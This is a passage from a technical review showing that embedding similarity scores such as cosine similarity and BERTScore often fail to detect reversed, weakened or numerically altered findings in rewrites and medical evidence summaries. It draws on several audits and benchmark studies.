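All nine configurations separated high-overlap pairs from low-overlap ones almost perfectly, with AUROCs between 0.975 and 1.000, partly because the two levels of overlap were far apart. When Frias compared pairs whose overlap differed by only about 0.08 to 0.16, the AUROCs ranged from 0.62 to 0.93. The scores still tracked these smaller differences in wording, but less reliably.

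The AUROCs for detecting whether a text had reversed the original ranged from 0.440 to 0.815. The median was 0.740 for hypotheses and 0.728 for constraints, so a typical encoder's scores were somewhat informative. The encoder used in the production system that Frias audited scored 0.535 and 0.440, which is about chance. That system shortens its embeddings to 256 numbers to save space, but restoring the full length gave 0.490 and 0.550, still about chance.

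The two strongest encoders, BGE and mxbai, did better at distinguishing complete reversals from paraphrases with the same overlap (about 0.72), which is the comparison closest to checking a rewrite. BGE scored 0.900 on hypotheses and 0.790 on constraints, and mxbai scored 0.895 and 0.820. These estimates are rough because there were only ten pairs of each kind. The confidence interval for BGE's 0.900 runs from 0.73 to 1.00, and only 8 of the 18 results of this type were clearly better than chance.

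Frias also simulated a naive test with the same texts, comparing high-overlap reversals with low-overlap paraphrases. The AUROC was exactly 0 in 13 of the 18 combinations of encoder and task, and at most 0.040 in the others. The encoders were the same as before, so the choice of pairs alone made it look as if they generally score reversals higher than paraphrases.

Differences in word overlap also misled Frias during the audit. In all 180 comparisons, reversing a text moved its embedding 2.6 to 10.3 times less than restating it. Frias briefly treated this as a headline finding before noticing that the reversals shared far more words with the originals than the restatements did. With overlap held equal, reversing a text moved its embedding further than restating it in 29 of 36 comparisons.

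The result from Blagec and colleagues therefore can't show that embeddings lack information about negation. It may still describe what a user encounters, because real inputs often have the same imbalance between reversals and restatements. A language model's rewrite of scientific text can differ from both patterns, since the model may reword a whole passage and introduce an error. Low-overlap pairs with opposite decisions represent this case, and simple negation tests omit them.

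The differences between encoders probably owe much to their training data. Chiang, Chuang and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the Blind Spot of Sentence Encoder Evaluation by HEROS*, compared 60 encoders on 6,000 sentence pairs with high overlap. They took 1,000 sentences from the online forum Reddit and made six versions of each: one with a synonym, one with an antonym, one with a random word, one with a typing error and two with negations. The results differed by type of training:

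- Encoders trained only to match questions with answers gave negated sentences high scores. A statement and its negation can both be answers to the same question, so this training gives little reason to separate them.
- Most encoders trained on paraphrase collections, which included labeled contradictions, were very sensitive to negations and antonyms.
- Encoders trained on 1.17 billion pairs of every available kind mostly scored negated sentences above sentences with a synonym. Data with labeled contradictions made up only 0.24 percent of their training.

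Two encoders with almost the same average on standard similarity benchmarks (81.07 and 81.12) handled negation very differently, so a benchmark ranking is a poor guide to which encoder will detect a reversed finding. But the Reddit sentences are informal and contain none of the numbers and qualifications typical of a research abstract.

### Why a fixed cutoff fails even with a good encoder

Software that accepts or rejects a rewrite needs a cutoff as well as a good ranking. Frias measured the resulting decisions by balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to faithful and distorted texts:

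$$\text{balanced accuracy}=\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{faithful texts accepted}}{\text{all faithful texts}}+\frac{\text{distorted texts rejected}}{\text{all distorted texts}}\right)$$

A check that accepts everything gets 0.5, however rare distortions are. Ordinary accuracy would flatter such a check if most rewrites were faithful.

An encoder can rank texts perfectly at each level of overlap and still get a poor balanced accuracy. Suppose it always gives these illustrative scores:

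| | High overlap | Low overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Same decision | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Opposite decision | 0.90 | 0.65 |

In each column the faithful text scores higher, so the stratified AUROC is 1. But a cutoff of 0.92 rejects the low-overlap faithful text, and a cutoff of 0.70 accepts the high-overlap reversal. If all four kinds of text are equally common, either cutoff has a balanced accuracy of 0.75, and no other cutoff does better. If the only inputs are high-overlap reversals and low-overlap faithful texts, a cutoff of 0.80 misclassifies all of them.

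Real encoders had the same problem. The best cutoffs for high-overlap and low-overlap pairs differed by 0.11 to 0.56, with a median of 0.264. Using one cutoff for both lowered balanced accuracy by 0.05 to 0.15 compared with using the best cutoff for each.

Frias also tried five cutoffs that software and vendors use or recommend, ranging from 0.30 to 0.95. Across 90 combinations of encoder, cutoff and task, balanced accuracy never exceeded 0.700, and the median was 0.525. Two of these cutoffs come from LlamaIndex and LangChain, popular toolkits for building applications on language models. LlamaIndex's evaluator accepts an answer as correct when its similarity to a reference answer reaches 0.8. Depending on the encoder, it accepted between 42.5 and 85 percent of the wrong answers in Frias's texts. LangChain's filter removes documents as redundant at 0.95. When two documents disagreed, it still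 dropped one of them in 20 to 90 percent of cases.

The same cutoff also has different effects with different encoders. In *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, Tacheny (2026) applied a cutoff of 0.8 to 1,379 sentence pairs. One encoder accepted 17.5 percent of them and another accepted 84.5 percent, while human raters put 24.5 percent at or above the equivalent point on their scale. Tacheny then fitted a curve for each encoder to convert its cosines to the human scale. Before the conversion, people had rated as few as 29 percent of an encoder's accepted pairs that highly. After it, the figure was between 79 and 86 percent for every encoder.

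Like baseline rescaling, this calibration makes scores easier to read but never reverses the order of two pairs. It also gives partial credit for shared content, as the human scale does, so a calibrated score still measures similarity rather than factual agreement.

Replacing cosine similarity with another measure of distance usually doesn't change the order either. Nikiema, Djiré and colleagues (2025), in *How Small Transformation Expose the Weakness of Semantic Similarity Measures*, report that Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between two embeddings, improved results by 24 to 66 percent over cosine similarity. But many encoders scale every embedding to length 1, and in that case the two measures are tied together:

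$$\lVert u-v\rVert=\sqrt{2\,(1-\cos(u,v))}$$

When embeddings have equal length, Euclidean distance falls as cosine similarity rises, so both measures rank pairs identically. A gain from Euclidean distance would have to come from differences in embedding length, or from how a study converts distances into scores and chooses its cutoffs. It wouldn't show that the encoder captured information about meaning that cosine similarity missed.

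### A guard that approved every change

The guard in the production system that Frias audited raises an alarm only if the semantic gap between an instruction and its rewrite exceeds 0.4 (a cosine similarity below 0.60). Frias tested it on 56 changes that broke the meaning and 15 faithful rewrites, and it raised no alarm for any of them.

In the instruction about chest tightness, one change turned "Withhold the study drug" into "Administer the study drug", and the cosine similarity was still 0.9608. The 56 distorted versions scored between 0.832 and 0.9997, so even the lowest was far above the cutoff. A few unusual examples couldn't account for this finding, so it is more robust than the comparisons between encoders.

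Raising the cutoff wouldn't have solved the problem, because the faithful rewrites scored between 0.869 and 0.993, entirely within the range of the distorted ones. Even when Frias used the correct answers to choose the best possible cutoff, balanced accuracy was 0.573 on the project's own examples and 0.550 on a separate collection.

The encoder did worst on kinds of change that matter in scientific writing. The table gives AUROCs for distinguishing each kind from faithful rewrites.

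| Change | Project's own examples | Separate collection |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker obligation ("must" to "should") | 0.000 | 0.125 |
| Different quantity or unit | 0.160 | 0.067 |
| Added negation | 0.433 | 0.442 |
| Deleted constraint | 0.480 | 0.467 |

Changing "must" to "should" weakens an instruction rather than a factual claim, but like changing "causes" to "may cause", it alters the strength of a sentence through one short word. Changed quantities are distortions in both kinds of text. The encoder scored close to chance on negation, the error researchers have studied most, so a test limited to negation would have missed its worst failures. There are few examples of each kind, and the overlap confounder also affects these figures, because Frias didn't match the wording of the changes and the faithful rewrites.

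The developers of such checks may not notice the problem, because their tests don't cover it. Frias examined the test suites of four software components, including those of the two toolkits, and found no case in which two texts shared their wording but differed in the decision they stated.

### Three repairs that didn't hold up

Frias tested three repairs an engineer might try. For the first two, Frias set any adjustable values using the 80 matched pairs and recorded predictions before running the test. The repairs then had to work on the guard's two collections: the project's own examples and 40 examples written in a separate session with no access to the project's texts or code.

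Switching to mxbai, one of the two strongest encoders, gave a balanced accuracy of 0.485 on the project's examples and 0.433 on the separate ones, both slightly worse than accepting everything. Mxbai had done well when reversals and paraphrases shared the same number of words with the original, but these collections were not balanced that way, and the guard still used a single cutoff.

Another repair took lexical overlap into account. It used logistic regression, which combines the cosine and the Jaccard index *J* into an estimated probability that the rewrite is faithful:

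$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a+b\cos(u,v)+cJ)}}$$

The constants *a*, *b* and *c* come from the training examples. In principle, the formula can require a higher cosine for rewrites that keep most of the original words. Frias predicted that the formula would score at least 0.70 on the separate collection, but it scored 0.533 there, compared with 0.750 on the project's examples.

The formula failed because the link between wording and meaning differed between the two collections. In the project's examples, faithful rewrites had overlaps between 0.11 and 0.50, while distorted ones averaged about 0.65, so high overlap was a useful warning sign. In the separate collection, faithful rewrites had overlaps from 0.06 to 0.79. A team that tested the formula only on its own examples would have thought it worked.

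An entailment model, which reads both texts together and predicts whether one supports the other, did no better. Its AUROC fell from 0.831 on the project's examples to 0.533 on the separate collection. The confidence interval for the second figure runs from 0.36 to 0.71, so the check could be worse than chance or moderately useful. This result covers only one model on short instructions, so entailment checks for scientific claims need to be tested separately.

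Small samples limit all three results. The separate collection has only ten faithful rewrites, so accepting or rejecting one more changes balanced accuracy by 0.05. One annotator labeled the audit's matched pairs. All the texts are short instructions about software or clinical procedures, and the "separate" author was a language model working in isolation, not another person. The audit shows that a repair can appear to work on familiar examples and then fail on new ones, but it doesn't measure how often the same checks would fail on research abstracts.

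### Encoders trained to notice negation

Changing the encoder's training is more promising than adjusting its scores afterward. Anschütz, Lozano and Groh (2023), in *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*, assembled 68,780 sentence pairs, half negations and half paraphrases. They added examples of ordinary translation errors and retrained two models. NegMPNet is a sentence encoder based on MPNet, a relative of BERT. NegBLEURT is a version of BLEURT, which takes two texts together as input and predicts a quality rating instead of comparing separate embeddings.

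They tested both on DEMETR, a collection of translations with planted errors. The table shows how sensitive each score was to five kinds of error, and a higher number means the score dropped more. BLEURT-20, the comparison model in the fourth column, is larger than the version of BLEURT they retrained.

| Planted error | MPNet encoder | NegMPNet | BLEURT-20 | NegBLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.14 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.93 |
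| Antonym | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Name replaced | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| Number replaced | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Adjective or adverb removed | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

The training worked for negation and partly carried over to antonyms. But NegMPNet's score still barely changed when a number was wrong, and replacing a name changed it less than before. In a trial report, it would be more likely to catch a false "did not reduce" than a wrong drug name or a dose of 14 mg in place of 4 mg.

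The improvement came with lower scores on other tasks, and the largest drops were on some scientific texts. On the biomedical benchmark that Blagec and colleagues used, NegMPNet's correlation with expert ratings fell from 80.4 to 64.5 out of 100. On SciFact, a test of finding evidence for scientific claims, its score fell from 65.6 to 30.8. The average over a broad set of tasks fell only from 58.8 to 57.2, because gains elsewhere partly offset these losses. One search test, on COVID-19 research, improved from 51.3 to 58.9. A laboratory that replaced its general encoder with NegMPNet might catch more negations but judge other aspects of similarity less well.

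Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) used more varied training examples in *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*. They had the language model GPT-3.5 write four negated and two hedged versions of each of about 31,000 sentences. They then trained the same MPNet encoder to place hedged versions close to the original and negated versions further away. The cosine between "Global warming is real" and "Global warming is a hoax" fell from 0.81 to 0.39. In a search test with pairs of contrasting queries that depend on negation, the share of pairs with correct rankings rose from 8.1 to 40.6 percent, where chance is 25 percent.

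Truong and colleagues also tested the encoder, HedgeMPNet, on biomedical statements that researchers had altered by hand. Its rank correlation with the intended scores rose from 16.2 to 47.3 out of 100. NegMPNet did slightly better, at 51.3. Both are large improvements, but neither is close to reliable enough to approve individual rewrites. HedgeMPNet's score on general search also fell from 43.1 to 35.8.

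HedgeMPNet's training has a further drawback for checking scientific certainty. It treats a sentence and its hedged version as a match, so it brings "drug A reduces blood pressure" and "drug A may reduce blood pressure" closer together. The biomedical test likewise gives a statement and its hedged version the maximum intended score of 1, compared with 0 for "there is no evidence" and −1 for a negation. This is reasonable if the goal is to separate hedging from denial, but an encoder could do very well on the test while ignoring a lost "may". Frias suggests building on hedging-aware training, yet the change from "must" to "should" was already among the hardest to detect in the audit, and this kind of training could make it harder.

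Similarity scores that are highly sensitive to negation can also cause false alarms. *PSF-Med* (2026) rephrased questions about medical images and measured the embedding distance between each rephrasing and its original with BioClinicalBERT, a model trained on clinical text. Rephrasings involving negation were further from the originals than other kinds, even when the clinical meaning was the same. A check built on such embeddings might reject "the lesion is not malignant" as a rewrite of "the lesion is benign".

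Training an encoder for a particular field can define more precisely which differences matter. *QureRadEmbed* (2026) points out that the training of general encoders doesn't specify how serious it is to get the side of the body, the severity or a measurement wrong in a radiology report. It trains an encoder to rank pairs of reports by how closely they agree clinically. An encoder for research findings would need a comparable ranking, and its designers would have to decide whether a wrong dose is worse than a missing "may". Frias's failed repairs are a reason to test any such encoder on texts by people who had no part in building it.

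## Summaries of medical evidence: BERTScore against expert and rubric ratings

Summaries of medical evidence are longer and more freely worded than the short instructions Frias tested, and a patient or doctor may act on them. Several research groups have compared BERTScore with expert ratings of such summaries, or inserted errors into them to see whether the score falls.

In *MedMeta*, Ha, Favre and Portet (2026) had language models write the conclusions of 81 published meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. The models worked from the abstracts of those earlier studies, 2,250 in all. In one condition, the researchers first reversed the factual claims in the abstracts. The models turned the false claims into coherent false conclusions, and BERTScore hardly changed.

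### Correct and reversed abstracts in MedMeta

The meta-analyses date from 2018 to 2025 and cover 24 medical specialties. Ha and colleagues kept only those whose conclusions seemed possible to infer from the abstracts alone. They used Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 for this check and later tested the same model.

In one of their conditions, a model saw only the title of the meta-analysis and reasoned step by step from what it had learned in training. In another, it also saw the correct abstracts, with a median of 11 per meta-analysis. In a third, it saw abstracts with reversed findings. To reverse a text, they prompted the model to write opposite but medically plausible findings and leave the description of the study's design and methods unchanged, so the reversed abstracts probably kept much of the original vocabulary.

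Ha and colleagues compared each generated conclusion with the published one in two ways. First, three language models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and Qwen3 235B) rated the match on a rubric from 0 to 5, and the researchers averaged the ratings. A 5 means the conclusions are equivalent, a 3 means the generated one includes the main findings but omits details, and a 0 means they contradict each other. Second, the researchers computed the F1 version of BERTScore, apparently without rescaling it.

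| Model | Rubric: title only | Rubric: correct abstracts | Rubric: reversed abstracts | BERTScore: title only | BERTScore: correct abstracts | BERTScore: reversed abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash 2.5 | 2.90 | 3.16 | 1.01 | 0.850 | 0.855 | 0.845 |
| o4-mini | 2.70 | 2.79 | 1.19 | 0.830 | 0.835 | 0.840 |
| MedGemma 27B | 2.17 | 2.72 | 1.00 | 0.840 | 0.840 | 0.843 |
| Gemma 27B | 1.77 | 2.58 | 0.98 | 0.845 | 0.840 | 0.840 |
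| Qwen3 8B | 2.27 | 2.72 | 1.03 | 0.835 | 0.840 | 0.845 |
| Qwen3 8B (reasoning) | 2.00 | 2.56 | 1.00 | 0.840 | 0.840 | 0.845 |
| Qwen3 8B-DeepSeek | 1.94 | 2.55 | 1.17 | 0.835 | 0.840 | 0.842 |

When the abstracts were reversed, the rubric score fell for all seven models, by 1.38 to 2.15 points. BERTScore fell for one model, stayed the same for one and rose for five. For Gemini Flash 2.5, the rubric score dropped from 3.16 to 1.01, while BERTScore fell only from 0.855 to 0.845. For Qwen3 8B, the rubric score dropped from 2.72 to 1.03, while BERTScore rose from 0.840 to 0.845.

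Average BERTScores also failed to reflect ordinary differences in quality, which are less serious than reversals. Gemma's rubric score was 0.81 points higher with the correct abstracts than with the title alone, but its BERTScore was 0.005 lower.

### How well the judges matched human raters

The comparison depends on the accuracy of the rubric scores, which came from language models. To check them, Ha and colleagues picked 20 of the meta-analyses at random and recruited nine annotators: three pharmacists, two biologists and four people with master's degrees in biohealth. The annotators averaged about two years of experience. Three annotators scored each conclusion on the same rubric.

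The correlation between the average human score and the average judge score ranged from 0.65 to 0.81, depending on the model and condition. These estimates are imprecise because each is based on only 20 conclusions. The 95 percent confidence interval for the 0.65 correlation is about 0.29 to 0.85.

Ha and colleagues also looked at the differences between human and judge scores, because correlation would stay high even if the judges were always a point too generous. Humans gave only 0.10 to 0.31 points more on average, but individual differences were much larger. For MedGemma with the correct abstracts, about 95 percent of them should fall between −1.18 and 1.46 points. The judges are therefore much more reliable for an average over 81 conclusions than for any single one.

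Human annotators rated only conclusions that Gemma and MedGemma wrote from the title alone or from the correct abstracts. They rated none written from the reversed abstracts, so the judges' agreement with people in that condition is unknown. But that agreement would have to be very poor to explain the result. The smallest drop, 1.38 points, is more than four times the largest average difference between judges and humans, and under the rubric, a human rater should give a contradictory conclusion 0.

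### What the averages can't show

The changes in BERTScore are small enough to be due to chance. Ha and colleagues report a standard error of about 0.011 for each average. With 81 conclusions, this implies a standard deviation of about 0.10 for individual scores, ten times the largest change between correct and reversed abstracts.

But the same meta-analyses appear in both conditions, so a fairer test compares the two scores for each one. If *s* is the standard deviation of the scores, *r* is the correlation between the paired scores and *n* is the number of pairs, the standard error of the average difference is:

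$$\text{SE}=\frac{s\sqrt{2(1-r)}}{\sqrt{n}}$$

If the paired scores were uncorrelated, the standard error would be 0.016, and Gemini's fall of 0.010 could easily be due to chance. If their correlation were 0.9, the standard error would be 0.005, half the size of the fall. A small average drop can therefore be fairly consistent across the pairs.

Scores for individual conclusions would show how often the conclusion from correct abstracts scored higher than the one from reversed abstracts, and whether BERTScore agrees with the rubric among conclusions written under the same condition. They are unlikely to show that BERTScore reliably detects false conclusions for the five models whose average rose when the abstracts were reversed, because the average would have fallen if false conclusions had consistently scored lower.

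Baseline rescaling would spread these averages out without reordering them. With the baseline of about 0.83 for the recommended English encoder, Gemini's scores become 0.15 with correct abstracts and 0.09 with reversed ones, and Qwen3 8B's become 0.06 and 0.09. All four scores, even those for the better conclusions, are close to 0, the value expected for unrelated sentences. The baseline may be too low or too high for MedMeta because it was computed from pairs of single sentences with one particular encoder.

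Other ways of rescaling can make tiny differences look important. *Abstracts or full text?* (2026), a comparison of methods for summarising biomedical papers for lay readers, puts each metric on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$x'=\frac{x-\min(x)}{\max(x)-\min(x)}$$

Applied to Qwen3 8B's three averages, this formula gives 0 for the title-only conclusions, 0.5 for those from correct abstracts and 1 for those from reversed abstracts. *Abstracts or full text?* measures factuality without BERTScore, using three metrics that compare the summary with its source. But those metrics count for only 27 percent of its overall score, while relevance, the category that includes BERTScore, counts for 36 percent.

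MedMeta also differs from the usual check on a rewrite because the models didn't introduce the errors. They reported what the reversed abstracts contained, so a check against those abstracts should have passed their conclusions. Only someone with the published conclusion or the original abstracts could have found the problem. The experiment shows that BERTScore can miss a false conclusion, but it doesn't measure how often models distort accurate sources.

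### Ranking whole systems

Even if single scores are unreliable, an average over many summaries might still rank summarising systems correctly. Wang, Otmakhova and colleagues examined this in *Automated Metrics for Medical Multi-Document Summarization Disagree with Human Evaluations* (2023), using six systems that summarised the studies behind Cochrane reviews, a series of medical evidence reviews. The systems predate today's chatbots, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

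Two annotators with undergraduate biomedical training compared 597 summaries with the reviewers' own conclusions. They checked the population, the treatment, the outcome, the direction of the effect and the strength of the claim. Five raters also compared summaries in pairs and chose the more accurate one. The table gives each system's rank, where 1 is best.

| System | BERTScore | Population, treatment and outcome | Direction of effect | Overall preference |
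|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITTC-1 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| ITTC-2 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| BART-large | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| LED-base-16k | 4 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| SciSpace | 1 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| BART | 6 | 3 | 5 | 5 |

The raters ranked SciSpace last, although it had the highest BERTScore. The correlation between the BERTScore and human rankings is −0.77 for population, treatment and outcome; −0.14 for direction; and −0.20 for overall preference.

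With six systems, a rank correlation must be beyond about ±0.89 to rule out chance, so these figures don't prove that BERTScore ranks systems backwards. Its ranking also changed with the set of summaries and the averaging method. On the task's public leaderboard, BERTScore put SciSpace last, and its ranks there correlate at 0.77 with overall preference. A developer could therefore have reached opposite conclusions about BERTScore from the same six systems, depending on which ranking they used.

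Wang and colleagues got better results with a more specific measure, which compared the populations, treatments and outcomes mentioned in each summary with those in the reviewers' conclusion. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.94 with the annotators' ranking on the same elements.

Repeated wording may have made the summaries harder to evaluate with BERTScore. Wang and colleagues found that some seven-word phrases appeared in up to 70 percent of a system's summaries. Some repeated phrases, such as "there is insufficient evidence to support the use", contain the main finding. A summary that includes such a phrase will often sound like a Cochrane conclusion, whether or not the phrase is true of the review.

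In a later competition, described in *Lessons from the TREC Plain Language Adaptation of Biomedical Abstracts (PLABA) track* (Ondov, Xia and colleagues, 2025), systems rewrote biomedical abstracts for the public, sentence by sentence. Experts judged whether each rewrite carried over the abstract's statements accurately. Ondov and colleagues also computed several automatic scores, including BERTScore, and conclude that reference-based metrics generally didn't correlate well with the experts' judgments.

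A shortage of references can't easily explain this. In the first year of the competition, each of the 400 test abstracts had four human rewrites as references, so an accurate sentence with unusual wording could resemble any of the four.

The same gap between scores and accuracy appears outside medicine. In *Beyond BLEU*, Nainia, Vignes-Lebbe and colleagues (2025) compared standard metrics, including BERTScore, with human ratings of answers to questions about plants. They found that high-scoring answers could still contain critical errors or omissions.

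### Errors planted in plain-language summaries

Expert ratings show whether a score agrees with people overall, but not which errors it detects. In *APPLS*, Guo, August and colleagues (2023) planted known kinds of errors in summaries of biomedical papers and tested 14 measures, including BERTScore. Their main collection contained 6,311 abstracts, each with a plain-language summary by the paper's authors or another expert.

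The researchers built each test summary from sentences of the abstract, chosen to match the plain-language summary as closely as possible, then translated it into German and back to vary the wording. They introduced one kind of change at a time and gradually extended it from a few places to every place where it was possible. A good measure should fall steadily as errors accumulate and stay level when the changes are harmless.

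BERTScore generally fell when Guo and colleagues negated sentences or replaced medical terms with related but wrong ones. It was worse at distinguishing harmful verb changes from harmless ones, because synonyms also changed the score. QAEval, which tests whether a summary can answer questions drawn from the reference, was the least affected by synonyms.

None of the automated metrics detected changed numbers, even when every number in a summary was wrong. Guo and colleagues made these changes by adding between 1 and 5 to numbers in the text. Adding that much to a count of 412 trial participants hardly matters, but it would turn a fall of 4 mmHg in blood pressure into one of 5 to 9 mmHg.

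BERTScore also penalised changes that improve a summary for lay readers. It fell when Guo and colleagues added definitions of technical terms or replaced sentences with simpler versions. Ratings by GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, changed in the intended direction with simplification and with factual errors in general.

These results are averages over thousands of summaries, so a visible decline doesn't mean the score would flag a single error in one summary. The starting texts were also imperfect. Two biologists compared a sample of them with the sentences before translation, and in 17 percent of their ratings they disagreed that the facts had been preserved.

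Guo and colleagues also surveyed papers from ACL 2022, a leading conference on language technology, and found a median reported BERTScore gain of 0.55 points on a 100-point scale. On the same scale, Gemini's BERTScore in MedMeta fell by 1.0 point when its conclusions became false. That drop is about twice the median reported gain, although the papers used different encoders and settings.

Later tests are meant to capture how serious an error is. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) creates several versions of an answer with increasingly severe errors to check whether a measure ranks them correctly or only detects an error. It also describes GO FIGURE, an earlier test of ten metrics in which the word-matching score ROUGE sometimes rose as a summary became more corrupted.

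*ReEvalMed* (2025) inserts clinically significant and insignificant errors into medical reports. It keeps much of the surrounding text the same for significant errors and deliberately cuts it for insignificant ones, so that metrics can't score well just because two reports look alike. This makes the test demanding, but it repeats the imbalance that misled Frias, since the serious errors come with high overlap and the trivial ones with low overlap. A similarity metric may therefore fail the test partly because text is missing, and not only because it weights the errors wrongly.

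Length alone can also lower BERTScore, though it shouldn't affect a measure of content. *Information Satisfaction* (2026), which covers general summaries, reports that the score fell at every step as a summary's prose became longer. This may partly explain why added definitions lowered the score in APPLS.

### Trial details rated by medical students

Planted errors may differ from those models make on their own. *FactPICO* (Joseph, Chen and colleagues, 2024) contains 345 plain-language summaries of 115 abstracts of randomised trials. GPT-4, Llama-2 and Alpaca each wrote 115 of the summaries. All three models are old, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of current models, but the summaries are still useful for testing automatic checks.

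Two fifth-year medical students rated, from 1 (missing) to 4 (accurate), how each summary described the trial's population, treatment, comparator and outcomes, and how well it reported the results. They also marked information the model had added and judged whether it was correct. About 31 percent of GPT-4's summaries and 38 percent of Llama-2's contained at least one false addition.

Some of the worst errors were omissions. One trial compared general healthy-eating advice with several levels of personalised advice, one of which included a genetic test related to the vitamin folate. GPT-4's summary left out the general advice and described a comparison between people with and without the risk gene. Every topic it mentioned was relevant, but a reader couldn't tell what the trial had compared.

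Joseph and colleagues then measured how well automatic checks agreed with the students' ratings of individual summaries. Each check in the table compares the summary with the original abstract. QAFactEval and QuestEval generate questions about the text and compare the answers, while AlignScore and DAE estimate whether the abstract supports the summary. The figures are rank correlations, and the last column uses the average of the students' ratings.

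| Check | Population | Treatment | Comparator | Outcome | Results | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QAFactEval | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| QuestEval | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| AlignScore | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| DAE | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4, after listing the trial's elements | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.63 |

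GPT-4 agreed with the students more closely than the specialised checks did, especially about comparators and results. Having it list the trial's elements first helped with comparators but made little difference overall. Ratings from three smaller language models had almost no correlation with the students' ratings (0.12 or less for the average rating). *Leveraging Hierarchical Organization for Medical Multi-document Summarization* (2025) later found a similar pattern in medical summaries. GPT-4's ratings had a correlation of 0.55 with human ratings of factuality, while several other factuality measures correlated only weakly.

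Even the correlations for the specialised checks may overstate how well the checks find errors. Alpaca's summaries copied much of the abstract and got the highest scores from both the students and the checks. If the calculation pools the three models, part of the agreement reflects the difference between copying and rephrasing, and the checks may be worse at finding errors among summaries that rephrase the abstract equally freely.

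Joseph and colleagues used BERTScore only to compare the students' written reasons with those of the language models, not to score the summaries, and it did badly. One student wrote that the comparator, a placebo, was mentioned. Llama-2 made the same point at greater length, but the rescaled BERTScore for the pair was −0.18, lower than expected for two unrelated sentences.

### Comparing with the source instead of a reference

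MedMeta, APPLS and the Cochrane study all used BERTScore to compare a model's text with a human-written reference. Ye, Simpson and Santos Rodriguez (2024), in *Using Similarity to Evaluate Factual Consistency in Summaries*, argue that comparing against such a reference explains much of why similarity scores perform poorly. A reference contains less information than the source and may include facts from elsewhere, so an accurate summary that selects different details can get a low score.

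Ye and colleagues tested the idea on about 10,000 summaries of English news articles that people had labelled as consistent or inconsistent with the article. They also introduced SBERTScore, which works like BERTScore but matches whole sentences instead of word pieces. For a summary with *n* sentence embeddings *s*₁ to *s*ₙ and a source with *m* sentence embeddings *d*₁ to *d*ₘ, its precision is:

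$$P=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{1\le j\le m}\cos(s_i,d_j)$$

The table gives balanced accuracy, where 0.5 is chance.

| Score | Compared with the reference | Compared with the source |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L (word matching) | 0.491 | 0.674 |
| BERTScore | 0.500 | 0.759 |
| SBERTScore | 0.499 | 0.779 |

Changing the comparison text raised both similarity scores from chance to nearly the level of specialised methods. Of these, QuestEval reached 0.758, SummaC, an entailment-based check, reached 0.782 or 0.789 depending on the version, and QAFactEval was the best at 0.817.

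The improvement depends on how the comparison is set up. The table reports precision; with F1, BERTScore dropped from about 0.76 to 0.71 and SBERTScore from 0.78 to 0.70. Averaging each text's sentence embeddings before comparing them gave 0.512, barely above chance. A user who compares a paper's averaged embedding with its summary's would therefore gain very little from using the source.

Comparing a summary with its source doesn't fix the problem with reversals either. Ye and colleagues compared "I like rainy days because they make me feel relaxed" with a paraphrase and a negated version. BERTScore was 0.988 for the paraphrase and 0.984 for the negation. SBERTScore separated them better, at 0.975 and 0.720, but it still rated the negation slightly above a sentence about listening to music on rainy days (0.701), which doesn't contradict the original. On one of the two main sets of news articles,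 SBERTScore also missed more than half of the errors in which models misused material from the article itself.

The reference doesn't fully explain MedMeta's results. The language-model judges were given the same two texts as BERTScore, the generated conclusion and the published one, and gave much lower ratings after the reversal. The reference therefore contained enough information to expose the false conclusions, but BERTScore failed to capture it. Whether a sentence-by-sentence comparison with the original abstracts would have worked better remains untested.

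Medical reference summaries have the weakness that Ye and colleagues describe. *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (2026) finds that most facts in doctors' summaries of hospital stays had no identifiable support in the records that the model received. For a general-purpose model, the word-matching score ROUGE-L correlated at 0.49 with how much of this unsupported content the model reproduced, but at only 0.10 with how much of the supported content it recovered. BERTScore showed the same pattern for that model, but its two correlations were similar for a medical model. A high score against a doctor's summary can therefore reflect correct guesses about facts that the records don't support.

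Good plain-language summaries add explanations that the source doesn't contain, which can lower their similarity scores. In FactPICO, GPT-4 explained whiplash as "an injury that happens if your head jerks hard". The medical students accepted this, but nothing in the abstract closely matches it. Llama-2 wrote that the drug raloxifene can help prevent diabetes from causing weak bones. On this point, the abstract gives only the study's aim, which was to determine whether the drug prevents such effects in rats, so the students marked the claim as false. The false claim would probably get a higher similarity score than the harmless whiplash explanation, because it names the same drug, disease and outcome as the abstract.

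## Lost hedges and widened claims in paraphrased findings

Ha and colleagues reversed the MedMeta abstracts on purpose. Language models also change findings without being asked, though usually by less. For example, they drop the word "may" or extend a result from one group of patients to patients in general.

In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how often models change the certainty of a finding. In one example, a radiology report listed a chronic lung disease among the possible explanations for extra space behind the breastbone. A paraphrase by Qwen3 8B, a small open model, attributed the space to the disease. A doctor who saw only the paraphrase might start treating a condition that the radiologist had listed as a possibility.

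### Measuring a change in certainty

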